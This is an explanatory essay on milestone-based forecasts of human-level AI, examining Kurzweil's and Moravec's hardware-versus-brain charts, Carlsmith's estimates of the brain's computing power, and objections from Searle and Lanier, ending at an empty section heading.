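# Matching Technology Milestones to Human Intelligence: How Valid Are Milestone-Based Forecasts?

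## What a milestone forecast claims

A milestone forecast predicts when machines will reach some level of intelligence by predicting something easier to measure, either when a quantity will pass a set value or when a particular event will happen. The best-known example is a chart by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published predictions with specific dates for artificial intelligence for more than thirty years. The chart plots how many calculations per second $1,000 buys in each year and marks four levels on the rising curve: an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain, and all human brains together. The forecast date for each level is the year the curve reaches it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison and expected cheap machines to have hardware that matches the brain in the 2020s. Forecasters still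 use estimates of the brain's computing power, in more elaborate ways, to predict the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that does the cognitive tasks people do about as well as people.

### Brains and computers on one scale

A human has around 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry signals through the brain, according to Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey of the evidence for Open Philanthropy. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre to its junctions with other cells, called synapses. There, the spike pushes the next neuron towards or away from firing, and the strength of the push changes with the past activity of both neurons. Kurzweil assumes that most of the brain's computation happens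 at synapses, and he calculates his figure for the brain by counting them and estimating how much computation each one does.

For computers, the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Kurzweil counts "calculations" and Moravec "instructions", which are not quite the same unit, so comparisons between authors are rough. They are usually good enough, because people disagree on this subject by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

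When a quantity grows exponentially, a tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is ten times too low makes the forecast date only a little over three years too early. This is why Kurzweil could be relaxed about his inputs ("I may be off by a year or two", he wrote in 1999). If the doubling time is two years, the same mistake makes the date nearly seven years too early.

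Moore's law, the most familiar trend of this sort, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil's broader curve tracks price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, regardless of the technology. His Scientific American article, *Merging of mind and machine*, says that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to run out by about 2020, when transistor features would be a few atoms thick, and looked to stacked chips, optical computing and molecular computing to continue the broader trend.

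### The dates on the chart, and how they moved

The claim most people remember is from Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): by 2019, a $1,000 computing device would roughly equal the computational ability of the human brain. He put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He had already made the same match, with the same brain figure, in an essay of about 1992, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He made it again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). A timeline of his predictions in the German trade magazine Computerwoche gives another version of the claim.

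| Text | Brain, calculations per second | One human brain for about $1,000 | All human brains for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paradigms and Paradoxes*, about 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | 2012 (a "personal neural computer") | no date |
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2019 or 2020 | about 2053, if his yearly doubling continues from 2020 |
| *Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10^16 | 2023 | 2049 |
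| Computerwoche timeline | 10^16 | 2020 | no date |

The predicted date for computers to match the brain was twenty years away in about 1992, still twenty years away in 1999, and eighteen years away in 2005. The estimate of the brain's capacity cannot explain the delay, because it stayed the same between the first two texts and then fell by half, which should have made the date one doubling period earlier. The change was in the estimates for computers. Some of it may come from what Kurzweil counted as a computer. In 1999 he gave 2020 for machines built around simple, repetitive neural-connection calculations and 2025 for an ordinary personal computer, and the 2005 book's date of 2023 falls between the two.

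The price also varies. The chapter summary for 2019 describes a $1,000 device, but the book's time line, as quoted in the critical blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), describes a $4,000 device, in 1999 dollars. The two prices differ by a factor of four, which is equivalent to two years at Kurzweil's rate of growth.

The 2005 appendix contains the formula behind its dates. With S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, it comes to

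log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2023, the exponent on 3.4 is 1.23, which gives about 4.5. Six times 4.5 is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second, the equivalent of one human brain. The growth rate itself keeps increasing because the year is in an exponent within an exponent. That is how the 2005 book could move the date for a single brain later, to 2023, and still move the date for all human brains (10 billion, in Kurzweil's round number) earlier, to 2049.

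The appendix doesn't calculate dates for the insect or the mouse, so readers have to take them from the drawing. In *Singularity missed*, the critic Piekniewski (2024) reads the insect label as 2001. The formula gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second for that year, so his reading implies that this is the computing power of an insect brain. Moravec (1998), on the web page for his book, equates insect brainpower with 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), which is several thousand times less. Kurzweil's formula passes that level in about 1985, so the insect's date changes by some sixteen years depending on whose estimate of its brainpower one uses. For the mouse, the formula gives 2006 if its brain performs 10^11 calculations per second and 2013 if it performs 10^13.

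Kurzweil's separate date for intelligence itself has hardly moved. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he answered, "I've consistently said 2029." His most recent book on the subject, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), again gives 2029 for human-level AI, though the Computerwoche timeline gives 2030 for machine intelligence that matches human intelligence "in range and subtlety". He gives 2045 for the singularity, by which he means a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Because the hardware date moved later while 2029 stayed the same, the gap between cheap hardware that matches the brain and a machine with human abilities has shrunk from about ten years in the 1999 book to six on the 2005 figures.

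### Four claims in one sentence

The 1999 sentence about 2019 sounds like a single prediction. It contains four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The forecast first assumes that the brain's work can be expressed as a number, here 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That number might be inaccurate, or there might be no single right number. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and reports no consensus among neuroscientists. He also notes that an amount of computation sufficient for the brain's tasks is not uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. Kurzweil gave two figures in 2005, 10^16 for reproducing what each brain region does and about 10^19 for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. His dates are based on the lower figure, and his formula does not reach the higher one until the early 2030s.

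The next step in the forecast is the claim that a machine that performs as many calculations as a brain can have that brain's abilities. This raises a question of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is said to measure. A vocabulary quiz may measure vocabulary accurately and still be a poor test of general intelligence if it mostly reflects schooling. Calculations per second can likewise be counted accurately, but Piekniewski thinks people fail to ask whether the count measures anything that deserves the label "mouse". He complains that they argue about whether the labels should sit further left or right on the curve and take it for granted that brains belong there at all.

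The chart illustrates the claim about the trend. In 1999 Kurzweil expected computing power to double about 23 times by 2020, at one doubling a year. That multiplies computing power by 8.4 million, which implies that the machine at the start of the count performed roughly 2.4 billion connection calculations per second. If doubling were slower, the forecast date would be too early even if the brain figure were exactly right.

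Last, a milestone forecast needs a way to tell that the milestone has arrived. For hardware, this can be checked against prices, but the person checking must first decide whether the price is $1,000 or $4,000, whether specialised chips count, and whether the machine must also match the brain's memory, which Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy only by 2023. Ability is harder to judge. Kurzweil's preferred measure is the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His chapter on 2019 describes frequent reports of computers passing the test, which knowledgeable observers reject because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short. He predicted a consensus that no machine had yet passed a valid test, but also growing controversy about this.

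Kurzweil forecast that computers in 2019 would match the human brain in computing power but not yet in ability. Comparing the intelligence of computers and people in 2019 therefore doesn't test his forecast.

### The argument that software will follow

Carlsmith describes the basic objection to forecasts of this kind, which is that hardware cannot do what a brain does without software, and the right software might be very hard to create. He adds that Moravec and Kurzweil both accept this and appeal to further arguments, which differ between the two.

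In his 1998 paper, Moravec argues from the history of the field that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. By his account, the computing power available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, the level he assigns to insects, for several decades because research budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but only $1 million machines in the 1970s. If he is right, the disappointing results of those years show what programs can do with that little computing power, and are weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to program. In an exchange that Carlsmith quotes, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

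Kurzweil relies more on brain science. He devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software, and in the appendix he names knowledge of human intelligence as a primary source of "the software of intelligence" and treats that knowledge as also growing exponentially. He told O'Keefe in 2013 that hardware and software were both progressing exponentially.

Pointing out the need for software therefore refutes neither Moravec nor Kurzweil. A critic of Moravec has to show that AI's abilities failed to keep up with hardware once researchers could afford the machines, and the history of AI can settle that. A critic of Kurzweil can argue either that neuroscience is producing usable designs much more slowly than chips are improving, or that better scans and more data about the brain do not add up to an understanding of it. If machines reached human ability by a method that owed little to the brain, Kurzweil's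 date might be right, but his reason for it would still be wrong.

### Milestones of hardware, ability and history

A brain's worth of computing for $1,000 is a hardware milestone because it concerns what machines are made of and what they cost. Hardware milestones are fairly easy to check and follow the steadiest trends, but using them to forecast human-level intelligence depends on whether more computing power leads to more ability.

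An ability milestone, such as a valid pass in the Turing test, mostly removes that step, because the machine has to demonstrate the ability itself. The difficulty is then in designing the test, since someone must decide which tasks represent intelligence, which people set the score to beat, and under what conditions they are tested. The trend is also harder to plot, because test scores have no natural unit like calculations per second.

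Some milestone forecasts are based on historical events and don't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart, for instance, plots the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. A forecast based on this chart depends on who chose the events.

Kurzweil's dates include a hardware milestone in 2023, an ability milestone in 2029 and a turning point in history in 2045. People often quote them as one timetable, but meeting the first on schedule would make the other two more likely only if the argument about software is sound.

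## Estimating the computing power of a human brain

Nobody can count a brain's calculations per second directly, because brains don't work in FLOP. Forecasters infer a figure from things biologists can measure, such as the number of synapses, the size of the retina or the energy the brain uses. Carlsmith groups their methods into four types. The first adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. The second scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. The third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and the fourth compares how fast brains and computers move information.

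### Counting signals at synapses

Kurzweil's 1999 figure comes from a short multiplication. He takes 10^11 neurons, gives each of them 10^3 connections, and lets each connection perform 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The weakest input is the rate of 200 calculations per second for each connection. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil uses a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which makes 200 times per second the fastest a connection can work. The estimate therefore assumes that every connection runs at full speed all the time.

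Real neurons fire far less often. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which rates mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but he gives the most weight to a calculation from energy use by Lennie (2003). Every spike uses energy, and Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. An average of 13 would use more than the whole body consumes. He estimated a rate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex. Averages from recordings may also be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, although some of the experts he consulted used rates as high as 10.

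He puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15. He then estimates how many FLOP it takes to model what happens when a spike arrives at a synapse. The simplest model needs only one, because the computer just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. His upper figure of 100 allows for complications. Sarpeshkar (2010), for example, assigns 40 FLOP to the way a synapse's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds and at least 10 more to learning.

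| Input | Kurzweil, 1999 | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Events per synapse per second | 200 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per event | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Kurzweil's estimate falls within Carlsmith's range partly by luck. If we keep his synapse count and his one calculation per event and change only the firing rate, the total drops to between 10^13 and 10^14, which is 200 to 2,000 times less than he published. The total returns to his published figure only if the brain has more synapses than he assumed or each event takes more computation.

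Carlsmith's range also depends heavily, as he acknowledges, on his decision to count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed time steps. Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complexity.

### How complicated is a single neuron?

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires, which may take roughly as much computation as modeling the synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but an average synapse receives one spike per second or fewer, while the model may have to recalculate the state of every neuron at each time step, perhaps a thousand times per second.

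The computing power needed to simulate the brain's neurons depends on the model. The simplest rule commonly used in artificial neural networks takes about one FLOP per update, so 10^11 neurons updating every 10 milliseconds need 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he again arrives at a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

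He puts learning in the same range, with less confidence. The brain also has slower chemical signals, electrical contacts between cells, and non-neuronal cells called glia that may process some information. He guesses that these add little to the total, because most are slower than ordinary spikes, less precisely aimed or less common, and because most experts with a view treat them as secondary. Several experts he interviewed were more open to high figures.

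The most striking evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a network seven layers deep, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, so most of the difficulty came from that type of receptor. Carlsmith calculates that the larger network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per millisecond. Each step is two FLOP, which makes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, or 20,000 times the top of his main range.

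Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence. The work was new and unpublished when he wrote, Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were trying to match the neuron's voltage and individual spikes more precisely than the brain's tasks may require. Also, predicting a system can take more computation than the system itself can perform. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. To address this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single biological neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very good evidence that neurons compute far more than simple models allow. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Carlsmith's project, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

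Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. Carlsmith shows this with a graphics chip, the V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. If the brain also uses many synapses for each useful operation, the estimates based on synapse counts are too high for the same reason. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons hint at this, because the activity seems to vary in only about ten independent ways, as though many cells were carrying the same information. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it.

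### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec (1998) estimates how much computation is needed to match one part of the brain, then scales that estimate up by size to the whole brain. This method does not require knowing how neurons compute. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, he uses the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do similar work.

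About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries signals about differences in brightness, across space or over time, in one small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten images per second. Robot vision programs use about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion of this kind. The retina's work therefore comes to

10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

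or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec's figure for the whole brain is 10^14 instructions per second.

This allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, so he has already assumed the kind of saving that synapse counts leave out. He also checks the estimate against the brain's memory. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain has 100 million megabytes, which matches the estimate of 100 million MIPS. This match is weak evidence, because the ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient, and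 Moravec notes that machines built for other jobs depart from it widely.

Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than the cell-by-cell method, partly because it is uncertain how much computation it would take to reproduce everything the retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where moving objects will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to different light levels. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina when it views natural images. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Some of the difference comes from the functions Moravec left out, and some probably comes from the harder task of predicting spikes, since a program can find an edge without reproducing every spike that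 a retina would send about it. Carlsmith suspects that these networks use much more computation than the retina's job requires, and he is unsure how they would scale to a million fibres.

The multiplier is also disputed. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and the brain 10^11, so scaling Moravec's retina estimate by neurons gives a factor of 1,000 and a whole-brain figure of 10^12. Scaling by synapses gives a factor of up to a million and a figure of up to 10^15. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, objected to scaling by volume because the tissues differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are exceptionally small and tightly packed, so counting them overstates the retina's share of the brain. Applying the full set of multipliers to both kinds of retina estimate gives results from 10^12 to 10^20.

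Even an accurate estimate of the retina's computing power might not scale to the rest of the brain. The retina probably changes less with experience, it specialises in a narrow set of tasks, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, whereas the cortex is full of loops. Moravec argued that scaling up from the retina could instead overestimate the brain's computing power, because vision matters so much to survival that the retina may have evolved to pack in more computation than average brain tissue. Several retina specialists nevertheless told Carlsmith that scaling up from the retina was reasonable.

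Carlsmith tries the same approach with the visual cortex, where the comparison is with programs that sort photographs into categories. One efficient program uses 10^9 FLOP per image, so at a human pace of ten images per second it needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To turn this into a figure for the brain, he has to guess what fraction of the brain's capacity does the same job, and how much bigger the program would have to be to do it as well as people do. For his middle case he assumes between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain and a program 100 times bigger:

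10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^16 with the smaller fraction

With his low and high guesses, the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the fraction has a definite meaning, comparing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Kurzweil made similar estimates in 2005, getting 10^14 from a program that locates sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. He based his dates on a higher figure, 10^16.

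### The limit set by energy

The third method needs no theory of how the brain computes. It starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the cost of losing information. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces both into one. The disorder that disappears from the computer has to reappear in its surroundings, as heat. The minimum energy for each bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

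1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Dividing 20 by 3 × 10^-21 gives a maximum of about 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second.

Sandberg (2016) published a ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22, a little over twice as high, which is a small difference for estimates on this subject. Carlsmith traces the difference to the energy per bit, which Sandberg put at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The formula gives that value at about 136 kelvin, far colder than any living brain, so 7 × 10^21 is the better figure.

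To compare the limit with a computer, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least eight bits. At that minimum, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could perform about 10^21 operations per second. Present designs for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erase around 512 bits, which would reduce the total to about 10^19.

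The brain could exceed the limit implied by Landauer's principle if it computed without erasing information. In theory, any computation can be done this way, by keeping enough information to run it backwards. Most of the physicists and computer scientists whom Carlsmith quotes on this point thought it very unlikely that brains do this, because brain tissue is warm, noisy and wasteful. A single spike in the cortex releases more than 10^10 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, to do as much useful work as one FLOP. Since the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, that would put it below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this type of argument more persuasive than Landauer's principle itself.

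The limit does help to interpret the single-neuron result. If every neuron performed the operations of that seven-layer network in the ordinary way, losing eight bits per FLOP, the brain would erase about 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than twice what its energy allows. So either neurons get the same result using much less energy, or the network performs more computation than the neuron. In both cases, 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second is the computing power needed to imitate the brain's neurons with that network, and we can infer little from it about how much ordinary computation goes on inside them.

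### Estimates from communication

A computer with fast processors still works slowly if data can't reach them in time. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, therefore compared brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the TEPS benchmark, a computer searches a large random network by following the links between points. AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

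AI Impacts converts the brain's TEPS to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in existing supercomputers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, reports that this ratio was fairly steady across eight top machines, at 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. Multiplying it by the brain's TEPS gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether the ratio is likely to be similar in brains. There is reason to doubt that it is, since engineers choose the balance between processing and communication to suit the programs that supercomputers run.

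Christiano's looser comparison points to a much lower figure. He judged that the brain moves information about as well as a single V100 chip, or worse, and Carlsmith notes that this would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and draws no conclusion from them.

### The spread of published figures

The largest estimates are for a different task, whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain's workings in software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power this would require at several levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for a simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules. The range reflects how much detail each model includes, not disagreement about a single quantity, and it doesn't establish how much detail is necessary. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on the subject,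 participants favoured levels requiring between 10^18 FLOP/s, for individual spiking neurons, and 10^25, for the chemistry of the cell's metabolism, though they were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

Figures above the energy limit can still be correct estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, because simulating a physical object often takes far more computation than the object itself performs. But they are probably much too high for a milestone forecast, which only concerns machines that can do the brain's tasks.

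| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Synaptic events, Kurzweil 1999 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Signals between cells, Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| One seven-layer network per neuron | 2 × 10^21 |
| Retina scaled by volume, Moravec | 10^14 |
| Moravec's retina figure with other multipliers | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
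| Energy limit, for 8-bit operations | at most about 10^21 |
| Communication, AI Impacts | about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Emulation by level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 to 10^43 |

AI Impacts collected published estimates of how much computing power would replicate the brain's relevant activities. The estimates ranged from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not review them and found some implausible at first sight. It also says it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

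### Why agreement between estimates proves little

The better-known estimates disagree less than this. Carlsmith lists nine published between 1989 and 2017, including Kurzweil's, that fall between about 10^12 and 10^17. All nine use the same method: they multiply a number of synapses by a firing rate and assign some amount of computation to each event. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for that range than agreement among nine independent estimates would be.

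The nine estimates differ mostly in their inputs. Tegmark (2017) multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron and one firing per second and gets 10^15. Bostrom (1998) uses half as many connections, a hundred times the firing rate and five bits per signal, and gets about 10^17. Freitas (1996) starts with a tenth as many neurons, gets 10^14 bits per second, and then divides by 64 because a supercomputer handles 64 bits at once, which leaves about 10^12. Comparing the estimates can't test their shared assumption about the scale at which the brain computes. They may all be too low if the relevant computation happens inside dendrites, or too high if it happens in large groups of neurons that duplicate one another's work.

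The same problem can affect methods that look different. AI Impacts estimates that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and that neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times per second. Multiplying the two low figures gives 1.8 × 10^13, and multiplying the two high figures gives 6.4 × 10^14, which is exactly AI Impacts' range for TEPS. The communication estimate is therefore also based on counting synapses, but it uses a conversion factor from supercomputers instead of a guess about FLOP per event. An error in the firing rate would shift both estimates in the same direction.

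Expert opinions can be correlated too. Carlsmith has the impression that researchers who favour simple models tend to favour them for synapses, dendrites and learning alike. Several researchers told him that views in the field, sometimes including their own, partly reflect gut feeling or the tradition a person trained in. He adds that his choice of interviewees may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

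Moravec's estimate is more independent, because it relies on what robot vision programs could do and needs no firing rate. It could have contradicted the synapse counts, but its result of 10^14 falls within Carlsmith's range. This agreement is weak evidence, because a range that spans a factor of 10,000 is easy to land in and other reasonable choices about the retina give results below and above it.

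### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a computer running suitable programs could match people at the brain's tasks with 10^15 FLOP/s. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are his subjective probabilities, and he points out that he is not a neuroscientist.

"More likely than not" allows for a probability of almost one half that 10^15 is too little, so a forecaster who uses 10^15 as the threshold for matching the brain runs a large risk of predicting the match too early. Kurzweil's 10^16 makes this error somewhat less likely.

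The judgement is also about how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but someone might design a bridge that uses far fewer.

Finally, the 10^15 FLOP/s figure assumes ample memory and fast enough connections between memory and processors. In practice, these often limit a machine before its processing speed does. When Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the strengths of all the synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The figure also covers only running a finished system, and training one takes data and much more computation. Carlsmith says that even if his best guesses are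 right, it does not follow that AI systems as capable as the brain will arrive soon.

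## Whether equal computing power means equal ability

Even if 10^15 FLOP/s were exactly the right figure for the brain's computing power, a forecaster would still need a reason to expect a computer with that much power to do what people do, and would have to say in what sense the computer and the brain were equal.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith returns to his comparison with bridges to show why the word "equivalent" is ambiguous. If the only bridge we can study is made of steel, we can't say how many bricks are equivalent to it until we say what the bricks have to match. He finds four groups of meanings in the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain".

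The most natural meaning is the minimum computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. A task here is a relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. A forecast of human-level AI needs this meaning, and Carlsmith thinks Moravec and Kurzweil may have intended it, though neither is clear. Studying a brain can only show that some amount is enough, not that it is the minimum. Paul Christiano expected that the brain does at least some tasks in nearly the most efficient way possible and needs most of its resources for them. If he is right, the minimum is close to what the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

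Another possible meaning is the computing power needed to do the tasks the way the brain does them. Estimates based on synapses fit this meaning best, but we still have to decide how closely the machine must imitate the brain. Simulating every molecule would imitate it more closely than simulating every spike, but would take vastly more computation. If we choose spikes because they are enough for the tasks, we are again asking what the tasks require.

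A more practical definition is the computing power needed by a system that people could actually create, since a very efficient program might exist that no engineer would ever think of and no training process would ever find. This definition matters most for forecasting a date, but estimating it requires knowing what engineering and training can achieve, and we can learn little about that from measuring the brain.

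Finally, some people compare the brain to other computers, as if it had a speed rating like a graphics chip. Engineers can rate a chip in FLOP/s because they built it to perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith thinks such analogies either turn into questions about the brain's tasks and methods or raise new questions.

A milestone forecast can shift unnoticed from a claim about computing power to a claim about ability. Counting synapses gives an estimate of the computing speed needed by a machine that works roughly as the brain does. If the estimate is good, some program could do the brain's tasks at that speed. The forecast then assumes that people will have written that program by the time they can afford the computer, and most critics attack this assumption.

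### Searle on simulation

The philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in 1999. He accepted for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, but objected that Kurzweil confuses simulating a thing with duplicating it. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach does not digest pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to think that a simulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

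John Searle argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, understood nothing about chess. He used a version of his Chinese Room argument, in which a man who can't play chess sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. The man looks up each one in a rule book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins without understanding anything about chess.

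By Searle's account, Kurzweil replies that implants in the ear's nerve pathways already do some of the nervous system's work, so surgeons could in principle replace the whole brain bit by bit without the mind disappearing. Searle answered that this argument abandons Kurzweil's main thesis, that only the computation matters. He had no objection in principle to artificial hardware that reproduces the brain's power to cause consciousness, but he denied that running the right program is enough to cause it. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that Searle assumes his conclusion.

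A forecast of human-level AI can be correct even if Searle is right, because it concerns what machines can do. He accepted that a chess computer is "more intelligent" than Kasparov in the loose sense that it gets better results. His argument does undermine the further claim in Kurzweil's book that machines will be conscious, which is what "spiritual" refers to in the title.

Searle also argued that people do very little that is literally computing, so a machine does not equal them just by computing better. This is a fair criticism of the view that speed alone amounts to intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the brain estimates, which require only that some number of FLOP, in the right order, would produce the same outputs as the brain, even if the brain itself performs nothing like a FLOP.

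### Slow progress in software

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, drew on his experience as a programmer to argue in his essay *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that speed and memory may grow exponentially while the quality of software does not. He called software "brittle", complained that computers responded to a keypress more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier, and accused people like Kurzweil of waiting for the software of intelligence to arrive by a miracle.

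Kurzweil agreed that sufficient hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" but disputed most of the rest. He pointed out that software already landed aircraft reliably. A speech recognition program cost $5,000 in 1985 and recognized 1,000 words, while in 2001 a far more accurate one cost $50 and recognized 100,000. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. His own teams of three or four people could do in a few months work that had taken a dozen or more people at least a year twenty-five years earlier.

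These numbers support Lanier's argument. Productivity that doubles every six years grows about tenfold in two decades, while computing power that doubles every year grows a millionfold. If programmers had to write human-level AI by hand, the date would depend almost entirely on their productivity, and Kurzweil gave no estimate of how much more productive they needed to become.

Kurzweil thought researchers would develop the software by working out the brain's methods region by region and copying them. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His main example was Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the models to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil therefore expected the software around 2030, about ten years after the hardware.

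### The complexity brake

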